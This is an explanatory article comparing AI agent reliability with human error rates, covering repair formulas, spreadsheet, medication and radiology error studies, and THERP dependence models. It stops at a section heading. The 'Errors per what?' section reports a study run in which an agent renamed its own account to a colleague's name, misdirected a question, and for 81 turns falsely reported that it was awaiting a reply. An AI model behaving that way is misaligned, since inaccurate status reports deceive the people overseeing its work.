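# Human error rates and self-correction as a baseline for AI agent reliability

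## What does it mean to compare an AI agent's errors with a person's?

Human reliability is the probability that a person performs a task to a sufficient standard. Safety engineers estimate it for places where a wrong action can kill, such as nuclear plants and hospitals, and psychologists have classified the errors people make. People now ask how reliable AI agents are, too. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. It might read a company's code, change a file, run the tests, and change the file again when they fail. Agents make errors, as a person doing the same job would, so it is natural to compare the two, but doing this well takes some care.

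Suppose a task takes 100 steps and each step has a 1% chance of error. The chance of getting every step right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 1,000 steps, an error-free run would happen about once in 23,000 attempts. Yet people write software, audit accounts and build houses, all of which take far more than 1,000 steps, and nobody thinks they do it without errors.

### Compounding and repair

What the calculation leaves out is repair. Let p be the chance of error at each step, r the share of errors that somebody repairs, and n the number of steps. Then, if the steps are independent of one another:

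chance that at least one error remains = 1 − (1 − p(1 − r))^n

With no repair, the chance that an error remains after 100 steps is the 63% given above. If 70% of errors are repaired, each step leaves a lasting error 0.3% of the time, and the chance that one remains after 100 steps falls to about 26%. In the table, the error rate stays at 1% per step and only the repair rate varies.

| Share of errors repaired | Chance that an error remains after 100 steps | Steps at which the chance of a clean result falls below half |
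|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 69 |
| 70% | 26% | 231 |
| 90% | 10% | 693 |
| 99% | 1% | 6,932 |

The workers in the top and bottom rows make errors equally often, but the one in the bottom row can take on a job a hundred times as long. Raising the repair rate from 90% to 95% helps as much as halving the error rate.

Arguments about AI have mostly used the version without r. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) credits its familiar form to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argued in 2023 that if a language model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) wrong with probability e, the chance of a correct text of n tokens shrinks as (1 − e)^n. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) rearranged the same formula to find how long a task a model can finish at a given success rate. They found the result hopeful, because a seemingly small gain in step accuracy, from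 99% to 99.9%, makes the feasible task ten times as long. They also noted that the formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, that steps are independent, and that the model never corrects itself. Their experiments showed that accuracy does not stay constant over a long task.

Whether errors are independent greatly affects how many runs are error-free. At a 1% error rate, 100 runs of the 100-step task would contain 100 errors. That would leave 99 runs clean if every error fell in the same run, but none if each run contained one error. The formula's 37% lies between these extremes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding a useful null model that nobody has confirmed as a law. It finds that runs tend to go fine or derail badly, which is closer to the first case, and that researchers cannot yet predict which runs will derail.

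An agent also has to repair an error before it ruins the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. With no recovery, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about six in ten survive. With these illustrative numbers, a contaminated run recovers before it fails five times out of six, so r in the formula is about 83%.

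*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a method that divides a task into the smallest possible steps, assigns each step to an agent that works only on that step, and corrects errors along the way. For a million-step run to finish without errors even half the time, uncorrected errors must be rarer than about 0.7 per million steps. The method requires a task that can be divided into such small steps, which rules out much professional work.

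### One pot of coffee

The terms for describing errors are easiest to learn from a simple example. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) uses making coffee, and that example can be extended to cover all the terms needed here.

The psychologist James Reason defined an *error* in 1990 as an occasion when a planned sequence of actions misses its intended outcome for some reason other than chance (quoted in the University of New Mexico's course *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*). If a power cut stops the coffee machine, nobody has erred. If the cook absent-mindedly pours milk into the water tank, that is a *slip*, because the plan was right but the cook carried it out wrongly. If the cook fills the machine and forgets about it, that is a *lapse*, or a forgotten step. If the cook carefully boils the water before pouring it into the machine, believing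 that this is how to make coffee, that is a *mistake*, because the cook did everything as planned but the plan was wrong.

*Detection* is noticing that an error has occurred, whether or not anyone knows its cause. A guest who sips the coffee and frowns has detected that something is wrong without identifying what. *Recovery* is undoing the error or containing its effects so that the task can still succeed. The cook can pour out the milk, rinse the tank and start again, or make the coffee in a saucepan if the machine is ruined.

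People detect slips and mistakes differently. A slip conflicts with what the person meant to do, so the cook may notice it with the carton still in hand. A mistake matches the person's intention, and Blavier and colleagues conclude that people can detect mistakes only through their outcomes. Two workers could therefore make errors equally often but correct very different shares of them, because one makes mostly slips and the other mostly mistakes.

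An *unrepaired error* is one that remains after all detection and recovery, as when the milky brew reaches the table. According to Reason's chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the great majority of errors have no consequences, and which ones do depends more on circumstances than on psychology. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, but the same kind of slip at the controls of Chernobyl in 1986 was a necessary part of the chain of events that led to the explosion. The 26% in the table is therefore the chance that an error remains, and the chance that the task fails may be much lower.

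The two remaining terms involve task length. The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. For the coffee, it might be high during the minute spent filling the machine and close to zero while the pot drips. The *time horizon* is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. A kitchen agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed at about half of the jobs that take a good cook an hour. It would succeed more often at shorter jobs like making coffee and less often at longer ones like cooking a wedding dinner.

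The research organisation METR, which introduced the time horizon measure for software work, fits a curve of an agent's success rate against the time that human experts need for each task. The horizon is the task time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, and rejects the common misreading that it is how long an agent can work by itself. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

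### Errors per what?

An error rate needs a denominator, and the choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between an agent and a person. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions. Counting the renaming and the misdirected message as the errors gives about two per 100 actions, or between five and six an hour. Counting every turn of waiting as well gives more than 80 per 100 actions. The agent failed the only task in the run, so its failure rate per task is 100%.

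Errors per action are hard to compare because people's and agents' actions differ in size. METR observes that agents often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial, so a single agent action may correspond to dozens of human ones. Retries can also make an agent's error rate look better than it is. A failing agent can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty, and harmless retries lower the rate by adding actions without adding errors. Errors per hour, by contrast, make a faster agent look worse. An agent that works five times as fast as a person and makes the same number of errors per task will make five times as many per hour. Errors per task avoid both problems but don't show how long the tasks were.

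The usual compromise is to measure tasks by how long they take skilled people, but this has faults too. METR gets most of its task lengths by paying skilled people to attempt the test tasks and averaging the times of the successful attempts. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that accounting for the failed human attempts raises the agents' horizons by 28 to 47%. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

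A 50% success rate can average over tasks an agent always completes and tasks it always fails, rather than reflect an even chance on each task. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5, a 2025 model with a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks the agent reliably completes could delegate those with far more confidence than the average would justify.

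### Which human?

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims of "human-level" performance depend on the benchmark and on the people who took it, who are often those easiest to recruit. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and calls the comparison class "human" ill-defined, because people differ so much in schooling, experience and access to tools. That seems too strong for practical purposes, since researchers can pick a group and describe it, but the groups they have picked are very different.

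Studies differ in which people they compare AI systems with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises a scale based on skilled adults, which labels a system competent, expert or virtuoso if it reaches their 50th, 90th or 99th percentile. METR's baseliners have about five years of relevant experience but start with no knowledge of the project, so they are more like new hires than veterans. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in designing AI experiments, has the most demanding human baseline of the four. It recruited 24 specialists, paid them to read up on the field first, had at least two attempt each task, and took the best attempt as the human score. An agent could therefore fall short of that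 score and still beat most of the specialists.

Even the label "expert" is too vague by itself. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, requires evaluators to state their experts' fields and qualifications because outsiders cannot otherwise interpret the comparison. Experts also make many mistakes on hard material. Specialists averaged about 70% on one set of PhD-level science questions that Romero and colleagues cite. In a position paper on human baselines, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) call for more rigour and transparency before anyone compares people with models.

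All of these baselines measure people whose answers nobody reviews, but in many workplaces a colleague checks an expert's work. The expert in the table leaves an error in 26% of 100-step tasks. If a colleague caught half of the remaining errors, that figure would drop to about 14%. An AI agent that left an error in 20% of such tasks would be better than the expert working alone but worse than the expert with a reviewer, so a journalist could accurately report either comparison in a headline.

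The 14% holds only if the colleague's errors are unrelated to the expert's. *Dependence* is the degree to which one failure makes a second more likely. For example, if the colleague shares the expert's false belief that the water should go in hot, the check won't catch the error. Reason describes recurrent "error traps", situations that keep producing the same error in different people, and these can mislead the reviewer as easily as the worker.

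### Two questions for one baseline

People appeal to human error rates for two purposes, and their arguments often shift from one to the other. The factual purpose is to find out how reliable an agent must be to keep working without anyone checking its steps before they take effect. This depends on the length of the task, the error rate, the share of errors repaired and how many of the rest do damage. If people who err at a known rate still finish long projects, then flawless steps aren't required, and we can ask which forms of repair make that possible.

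The normative purpose is to decide how reliable an agent should be before anyone allows it to work that way. Measurements of agents and people are not enough to set this *acceptance standard*, because it also depends on who would suffer from the errors and what risk they can fairly be asked to bear. A regulator might require an agent to match a person or do much better, or might accept worse performance where little is at stake.

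An agent can be able to finish long tasks and still make harmful errors, or the reverse. If it completes week-long projects but occasionally pays an invoice twice, its owner may still refuse to give it access to the bank account. An agent that stops whenever it is unsure may do almost no harm but also complete almost nothing.

*Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a page of the psychologist Gary Marcus's newsletter, shows how easily questions about what can be measured merge with questions about what is acceptable. It correctly observes that an agent with a 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks is transformative if a person reviews the output and keeps the good half, but disastrous if the output goes straight to a customer. It then puts the threshold for autonomous commercial use between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the domain, without data to support the range. Measurement could in principle determine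 part of such a threshold, such as the failure rate at which clearing up costs more than the agent saves, but the rest is a judgement about what customers should tolerate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) gives a wider range of success rates that useful work may demand, from 80% to 99.9999%.

The two purposes also call for comparisons with different people. A person working alone, who has to catch and fix their own mistakes, is the useful comparison for learning whether an agent could keep going alone. Whether to let it do so depends on how it compares with the arrangement it would replace, which may well be an expert whose work a colleague checks.

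## How often do skilled people make mistakes?

Raymond Panko, a spreadsheet researcher at the University of Hawaii, has collected measurements of human error from many fields. He usually reports them as a *base error rate*, the long-run average number of errors per 100 actions of one kind. For mechanical actions such as typing or pointing to a cell, Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, gives a rate of 0.2% to 0.5%. For simple but nontrivial thinking, such as doing a calculation or writing a program statement, Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, gives 1% to 5%, and lists these studies of code and spreadsheets:

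| Sample | Unit | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6,000 code inspections in industry | Line of code | 1.9% |
| National Software Quality Experiment | Line of code | 2.0% |
| 2,500 code inspections at Cisco Systems | Line of code | 3.2% |
| AT&T, 2.5 million lines over eight software releases | Line of code | 3.7% |
| 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone | Spreadsheet cell | 3.9% |

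The four code samples cover about 10,000 inspections, in which programmers read through a module looking for errors. Inspectors overlook some errors, so the true rates are probably higher. The newest sample dates from 2006. In the spreadsheet studies, participants built a small spreadsheet from a word problem, such as a two-year income statement. Because the researchers knew the right answer, they could find every error. However, most participants in the experiments listed in *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) were undergraduates, so the spreadsheet rate describes students more than professionals.

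*Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003) stresses that these rates mostly count errors that remained after the worker had already corrected some. In the notation of the repair formula, they estimate p(1 − r) rather than p, where r is the worker's own repair rate. Taking 3.9% as p and then allowing for self-correction would count the corrections twice. Two early studies in Panko's 2000 list counted errors before participants could fix them. They found errors in 21% and 9.3% of formula cells, even though the participants (14 in one study and 21 in the other) were experienced developers.

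Error rates need to be measured because people can underestimate how often they err. In Panko's 2003 experiment, 35 students built the slow-cooker spreadsheet alone and then estimated the chance that they had made an error. Their average estimate was 18%, but 86% had made one. Among 15 groups of three, only 27% made an error, so individual error rates may not predict team error rates well.

### Errors in finished spreadsheets

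If a few percent of cells are wrong, most large spreadsheets should contain an error. Panko's 2016 paper combines close inspections of 85 spreadsheets in operational use, each taking several days, and reports errors in 94% of them. The rate is also high when trivial errors are excluded. Two accounting firms supplied 45 of the spreadsheets. One counted only spreadsheets that were off by at least 5%, the other counted only major errors, and both reported a rate of 91%.

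A bigger concern is how the spreadsheets were selected. Organisations that pay an auditor to spend days on a spreadsheet probably choose large and complicated ones, so 94% is probably too high for spreadsheets in general. Panko's 2000 list covers audits of 367 spreadsheets, which found errors in only 24%. That average was pulled down by a single audit of 273 spreadsheets, which counted only errors large enough to require an additional tax payment and found them in 11%. Panko reasonably gives more weight to the later audits, because most of the older ones used methods that would probably miss most errors.

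In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008), two researchers independently audited each of 25 spreadsheets from five organisations and raised 381 issues in total. After discussing every issue with the spreadsheet's developer, they classed 117 as errors. Of these, 47 had no effect on any result, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell happened to hold the right value. Sixteen of the 25 spreadsheets (64%) had at least one error, and at most 11 had an error that changed a number. Four errors changed a result by more than 100%, and the largest in dollar terms was over $100 million.

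This sample probably understates how often spreadsheet developers make errors. The developers were volunteers, and the researchers had asked them for spreadsheets they understood well. The developers also had a say in what counted as an error, and some admitted that a formula "wasn't quite right" but accepted it because it gave the right answer. Results varied widely between organisations, from no errors in all five spreadsheets from one small consulting firm to 44 in a single spreadsheet from another organisation.

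Error rates per cell are hard to interpret because people copy formulas, which repeats any mistakes in them. In an earlier study of 50 operational spreadsheets, Powell and colleagues found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on how they defined an error. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) compares the higher figure, 1.79% of 270,722 formulas, with an average of 5.2% of cells that Panko had calculated from 43 other spreadsheets. It also reports that each separate error in the 50 spreadsheets affected about ten cells, so they contained about 4,800 wrong cells but only about 480 separate errors, or one for every 560 formulas.

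*Correctness is not enough* (2008) found that typical spreadsheets had between 3,000 and 150,000 formula cells but only 35 to 350 unique formulas. If 2% of unique formulas are wrong, a spreadsheet with 35 of them has about an even chance of containing an error, and one with 350 almost certainly contains an error. If the 2% rate applied to every formula cell instead, each of these spreadsheets would almost certainly contain an error.

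The auditors of the 50 spreadsheets may also have missed many errors. According to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), they spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and may have undercounted the kinds of error that inspection software cannot find.

### Medicines, diagnoses and scans

The most direct measurements of professional error come from hospital drug rounds, where an observer follows a nurse and compares each dose with the prescription. In *Evaluation of drug administration errors in a teaching hospital* (2012), Berdot, Sabatier and colleagues observed 28 nurses in Paris through 1,501 opportunities for error. The nurses made at least one error in 27.6% of these opportunities. Most errors were doses given more than an hour early or late, and without timing errors the rate was 7.5%. An expert panel judged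 that 94% of the errors had no clinical impact and that none was life-threatening. But the observer stepped in three times, once when a nurse was about to give five drugs to the wrong patient.

*Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* (Berdot, Gillaizeau and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 66 studies. In its main group of 34 studies, the median error rate without timing errors was 10.5%, but a quarter of the studies found less than 7.3% and another quarter more than 21.7%. Where studies included timing errors, the median was 25.2%. Particular errors were much less common, with median rates of 1.4% of opportunities for a wrong dose and 0.3% for an unauthorised drug. Another review, *Drug administration errors in Latin America*, reports a similar median of 9.7% without timing errors, and a median of 32% with them.

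Some studies find far higher rates. *Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates* reports at least one error in 68% of 1,093 doses given to newborns in intensive care. *How to get over with medication errors underestimation* reports an error in 98.8% of doses in three transplant wards. It attributes the variation between studies partly to definitions, since some count poor aseptic technique or a late dose as an error and others don't. An intravenous dose also takes several steps to prepare and give, and an error at any step makes the dose count as wrong.

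Researchers usually measure diagnostic errors by reviewing patients' records afterwards. In *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021) had pairs of general practitioners review 2,057 consultations at 21 English practices. The reviewers agreed that 4.3% of consultations involved at least a possible missed opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis. They judged that 37% of these led to moderate or severe avoidable harm. About half of the consultations involved no new diagnosis, so the rate of missed opportunities would be roughly twice as high among consultations with a diagnosis to make.

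Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues cite a well-known estimate that diagnostic errors affect about 5% of US adults in outpatient care each year, or 12 million people. This figure resembles the English result, but it counts people per year, and one person may see a doctor many times in a year. It is also extrapolated from three studies, two of them about cancer. The evidence on emergency departments is even weaker. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* traces a much-publicised estimate of 7.4 million misdiagnosed US patients to four small studies from other countries.

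Rates per hospital patient are higher. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) found at least one diagnostic error in 15% of 347 Swiss patients. They cite earlier estimates of 5% to 13% for outpatients and 5% to 23% for inpatients. Doctors make many diagnostic decisions during a hospital stay, so their error rate per decision may be much lower than 15%.

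*Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) gives an error rate of about 3% to 5% for the imaging studies radiologists report in daily practice, but retrospective research gives an average of about 30%. Much of this gap probably comes from the choice of scans. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* gives an error rate of about 4% for an ordinary mix of normal and abnormal scans, and 33% for scans that contain an abnormality. The same radiologist could have both rates if about one scan in eight is abnormal and errors on normal scans are rare.

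The gap is even wider in breast screening. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England, each examined by two experts. Screening detected cancer in 8,761 women, and another 2,046 developed symptoms of cancer within three years. If all 2,046 were misses, the experts missed a cancer in 0.2% of the women they screened, but missed 19% of the cancers. Some of the tumours may have appeared after the scan, so both figures are upper limits.

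### Who decides what counts as an error?

Most professional work has no known right answer to check against, unlike a spreadsheet built from a word problem. Researchers therefore rely on other professionals to judge what the right decision would have been, and those professionals often disagree. When Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues' reviewers worked independently, at least one flagged a missed opportunity in 207 consultations, but both did in only 35. Counting every flagged consultation would give an error rate of 10%, and counting only those that both flagged would give 1.7%. The published 4.3% reflects what they agreed on after discussing the cases. In the Swiss study, Marx and colleagues' two reviewers had independently agreed on only 18 of the 52 patients whom the team finally classed as misdiagnosed.

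Errors are easier to see once the outcome is known. Brady describes a study in which radiologists reread the earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with breast cancer. They found signs of cancer in 41% when reading blind and in 75% when they knew about the diagnosis. Knowing the outcome therefore nearly doubled the number of cancers that the original radiologists appeared to have missed.

Radiologists also disagree with their own earlier readings. In another study that Brady cites, three experienced radiologists reinterpreted 60 abdominal and pelvic scans, half of which they had originally reported. They disagreed in a major way with a colleague's report in 26% of cases and with their own earlier report in 32%. When two readings conflict, at least one must be incomplete or wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which, and Brady prefers the word "discrepancy" for many such cases.

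### What experience changes

According to Panko's account of studies in several fields, novices err about twice as often as experienced workers, and the error rate stops falling appreciably after about six months at a task. Panko also reproduces estimates by Swain and Guttman (1983) in which novices do as well as experienced workers on step-by-step tasks in good conditions, but err twice as often when the task requires diagnosis and decisions, or when stress is moderately high.

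One of Panko's own experiments gave three groups the same simple spreadsheet task. Undergraduates made errors in 2.2% of cells, business students with little experience of building spreadsheets in 2.1%, and business students with at least 250 hours of that experience in 1.1%. That fits the two-to-one rule, but the experienced group had only 17 people and the difference was not statistically significant. In a Paris study by Berdot, Sabatier and colleagues, older nurses tended to make fewer errors, but that sample was also too small to rule out chance.

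An experiment described by Panko suggests that experience doesn't eliminate errors. Nine highly experienced developers built three spreadsheets each. They made errors in 63% of the spreadsheets, and every developer made at least one error. On average, they were "quite confident" that their work was accurate.

Comparisons of trainee radiologists with their seniors may overstate the effect of experience. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* reports that consultants found discrepancies in 14.5% of 993 scans that residents had read overnight, though well under half of those discrepancies would have changed the patient's treatment. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* reports discrepancies in 14% of 1,250 scans, and major ones in 6%. The experienced radiologists in Brady's example disagreed with their own earlier reports more often than this, so some of the residents'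 "errors" may be ordinary disagreement. But the studies used different methods and scans, so they don't show that residents are as accurate as consultants.

If experience only halved the error rate, a professional could take on a job just twice as long as a novice could with the same chance of making no errors. Experienced professionals can do much more than that, so most of their advantage probably lies in working faster, knowing how to do things a novice can't attempt, and repairing what goes wrong. Studies that compare error rates on a task simple enough for both novices and professionals don't measure much of this advantage.

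### Stress, fatigue and long sessions

Swain and Guttman estimated that experienced workers err more often under very low or moderately high stress than under a comfortable load. A heavier load can affect some kinds of error and not others. Berdot, Sabatier and colleagues found in a Paris study that each additional patient in a nurse's care raised the odds of an error by about 22%. When they left out timing errors, the association disappeared and may even have reversed. The busier nurses were apparently late more often, but no more likely to give the wrong drug or dose.

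Psychologists have long believed that people miss more signals the longer they keep watch, an effect called the *vigilance decrement*. It was first seen in radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes and fewer aircraft after about 45. In the classic laboratory study, Royal Air Force observers spent two hours watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and their performance also dropped after half an hour. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 indexed studies of the effect but only four from real working conditions, and the results of those four were mixed.

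One study followed 360 experts who read mammograms at their own pace and took breaks when they chose. Their ability to detect cancer did not measurably change over as many as 200 women's mammograms read without a break of 20 minutes or more, and they raised fewer false alarms as they went on. They recalled 4.7% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.2% by the 200th woman, while the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The same pattern appeared in sessions of every length, so it was not merely the result of faster readers working longer.

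Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts became more reluctant to recall women, so they may not have become better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Such reluctance would reduce false alarms and could in principle cause more misses. An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women did find that correct detections fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by about 19%. That study could not rule out that harder cases came at particular points in the session.

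The tasks in both studies are much more relevant to professional work than watching a clock hand, but the sessions lasted a few hours at most. Most experts in the English study would have needed about two hours to read 200 cases. There is little evidence on longer periods. The Paris nurses' errors rose towards the end of the week, but the trend was not statistically significant. It is therefore too early to assume either that people get steadily worse over a long project or that their error rate stays constant.

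### Do error rates converge across fields?

Panko describes a "Grand Unification" of human error research in the 1980s, when researchers in different fields found nearly identical error rates for tasks of comparable complexity. The averages are similar, at 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code, 3.9% of spreadsheet cells, 4.3% of consultations, and 3% to 5% of radiology studies. But these units involve very different amounts of work. An expert typically examines one woman's mammograms in 36 seconds, while a consultation may involve taking a history, examining the patient, and choosing tests. If people erred at a fixed rate per judgement, the larger units should have higher error rates. They don't, which suggests that the agreement is partly a coincidence of what researchers chose to count.

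The rates also vary widely within each field. In Panko's 2000 list of spreadsheet experiments, the cell error rate for people working alone ranges from 1.1% to 17%, even excluding the two studies that counted errors before correction. The high figures come from a study that counted only cells linking one spreadsheet to another, which may be unusually difficult. This shows a weakness in the theory, because without an independent measure of complexity, any task with a high error rate can be called more complex.

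Strong expectations may also have made the evidence look more uniform. In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko writes that if spreadsheet studies had disagreed with results from other fields, "the spreadsheet research would certainly be wrong". That gives the general rule too much weight, since a different result might have shown an exception to it.

Skilled people working alone usually leave errors in roughly 1% to 10% of nontrivial items, where an item is something like a formula, a dose or a consultation, and a slightly late dose doesn't count as an error. Counting over a larger set of items can give lower rates, such as one separate error per 560 spreadsheet formulas or one missed cancer per 520 women screened. Even these rates are more than two thousand times too high for a 50% chance of completing a million steps without a lasting error.

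## How do safety engineers estimate the chance that a person fails a task?

Field studies give average error rates over thousands of doses or formulas, but a safety engineer often needs the chance that someone fails one particular task, such as opening a valve during an accident that has never happened at the plant. Because nobody has yet had to do that task, engineers have no record of failures to count, so they estimate the chance from the error rates of the smaller actions involved. This is called *human reliability analysis*. Its basic quantity is the *human error probability*, which is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error, for a given task under given conditions.

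Nuclear engineers needed estimates of human error because they were already calculating the risk of accidents from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. A backup pump that starts 999 times out of 1,000 adds much less safety if operators forget to switch it on one time in 20. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, warn that leaving human error out of a risk study can lead to dangerous conclusions. They point to the accidents at Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island, which show that people can start an accident, make it worse, or limit the damage.

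Designers also had to decide which safety actions to automate and which to leave to operators. In *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982) put 24 groups of operators through ten exercises in a control-room simulator, mainly to time their responses. Their limited data on forgotten actions gave an error rate above 5%. At the time, most of the figures analysts used for nuclear operators came from other fields, such as aviation and the military, or from expert opinion.

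### THERP, step by step

Swain and Guttmann's handbook, finalized in 1983, sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). In one example, a technician calibrates three setpoints, the levels at which instruments trigger a response, and analysts want to know the chance that all three end up wrong.

Safety engineers first break the job into actions. For example, a technician sets up the test equipment, then checks each setpoint in turn and adjusts any that seem off.

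Engineers then assign each action a nominal error probability. Swain and Guttmann put the chance of a faulty setup at 0.01. Their general figure for forgetting a simple step or doing it wrong is 0.003.

Analysts then adjust these figures for *performance-shaping factors*, the conditions that make errors more or less likely, such as the layout of the controls, the quality of the written instructions, and the worker's stress and experience. If an analyst judges that the conditions double the chance of error, 0.003 becomes 0.006.

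The analyst must also allow for dependence between errors and recovery from them. If the technician had an independent 0.01 chance of getting each setpoint wrong, all three would be wrong once in a million jobs. But a faulty setup makes all three setpoints seem to be off, and the technician may "correct" every one of them. Swain and Guttmann assume that the technician adjusts the first setpoint without suspecting a fault. They assume that when the second also needs adjusting, nine technicians in ten become suspicious, recheck the equipment and find the error, while the tenth remains unsuspicious even at the third.

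Finally, the analyst draws an event tree, a diagram that forks at each action into a branch for success and a branch for failure. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that path, and adding up the paths that end in failure gives the chance that the job fails. Here only one path matters:

0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.001

That is a thousand times the estimate for three independent errors, even though the technician repairs 90% of faulty setups.

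Swain and Guttmann then suppose that half of the faulty setups cause a small miscalibration and half a large one. A large one makes the technician suspicious 90% of the time at the first setpoint and 99% of the time at the second. The chance that all three setpoints end up wrong falls to about 0.0005, and 99% of that chance comes from small miscalibrations. The technician is much more likely to catch a large error than a small one, because a small one looks like ordinary drift.

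Nobody measured the 90% or most of the other numbers. Swain and Guttmann say they mostly extrapolated from loosely related measurements or used their best judgement, which they call "a regrettable state of affairs". They expected the results to be good enough to compare designs and procedures, and to roughly compare plants. They also quote the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, who compared such a handbook to a surgery manual for a ship's captain, which is useful for many things but can't replace a surgeon for some operations.

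### Dependence between a worker and a checker

For the technician, Swain and Guttmann estimated directly how one failure affects the next. When analysts can't make a direct estimate, they choose one of five levels of dependence. In the table, N is the nominal probability that a checker misses an error. The table shows the results for an N of 0.01 and a worker who also errs in 1% of tasks.

| Dependence | Formula | Chance that the checker misses the worker's error | Errors that get past both, per million tasks |
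|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 100 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 595 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 1,514 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 5,050 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that all five formulas are versions of d + (1 − d)N, with d equal to 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. We can think of d as the chance that whatever misled the worker also misleads the checker. Otherwise, the checker misses the error at the usual rate, N. A more careful checker therefore helps little when dependence is high. Cutting N from 0.01 to 0.001 makes a miss ten times rarer at zero dependence, but at high dependence (d = 1/2) it only lowers the chance of a miss from 0.505 to 0.5005.

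Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume more dependence when two actions are close together in time or space, or when two people have similar training, status and responsibilities. An analyst who is unsure between two levels of dependence should usually pick the higher one.

They illustrate the levels with a person who checks their own tax return. Adding up a column of figures again in the same order has high dependence, because the person is likely to repeat the same error. Adding from the bottom up reduces the dependence to low, and repeating the arithmetic a day later without looking at the first attempt reduces it to about zero. A fresh look removes dependence for what Reason calls slips, but it won't help much with what he calls mistakes, such as misreading an ambiguous instruction on the form, because the person will probably misread it again.

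Swain and Guttmann chose the values of d largely because the results seemed believable. They considered a logarithmic scale, but for two tasks that each had a nominal error probability of 0.003, the chance of failing both came out at about 0.00004 even with low dependence, which they thought was unrealistically small. They also tried spacing the levels evenly, at about 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but this made the step from zero to low dependence too large. They wanted analysts to use real data wherever it existed, but according to Yang and Park, analysts have used the formulas unchanged for more than 40 years.

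Yang and Park estimated d from the errors of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For one pair of actions, the students failed the first in 25% of trials and failed both in 2 of 15 trials. So when they failed the first action, they also failed the second about 53% of the time, which makes d about 0.53. Across eight pairs, d ranged from 0.2 to 1, so even the lowest value was above THERP's "moderate" level.

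These estimates are very uncertain because each rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. They are probably also too high for typical pairs, since all eight pairs had at least one joint failure. The same student performed both actions in each pair, so the results don't show how well a second person would have checked the work.

### HEART, SPAR-H and IDHEAS

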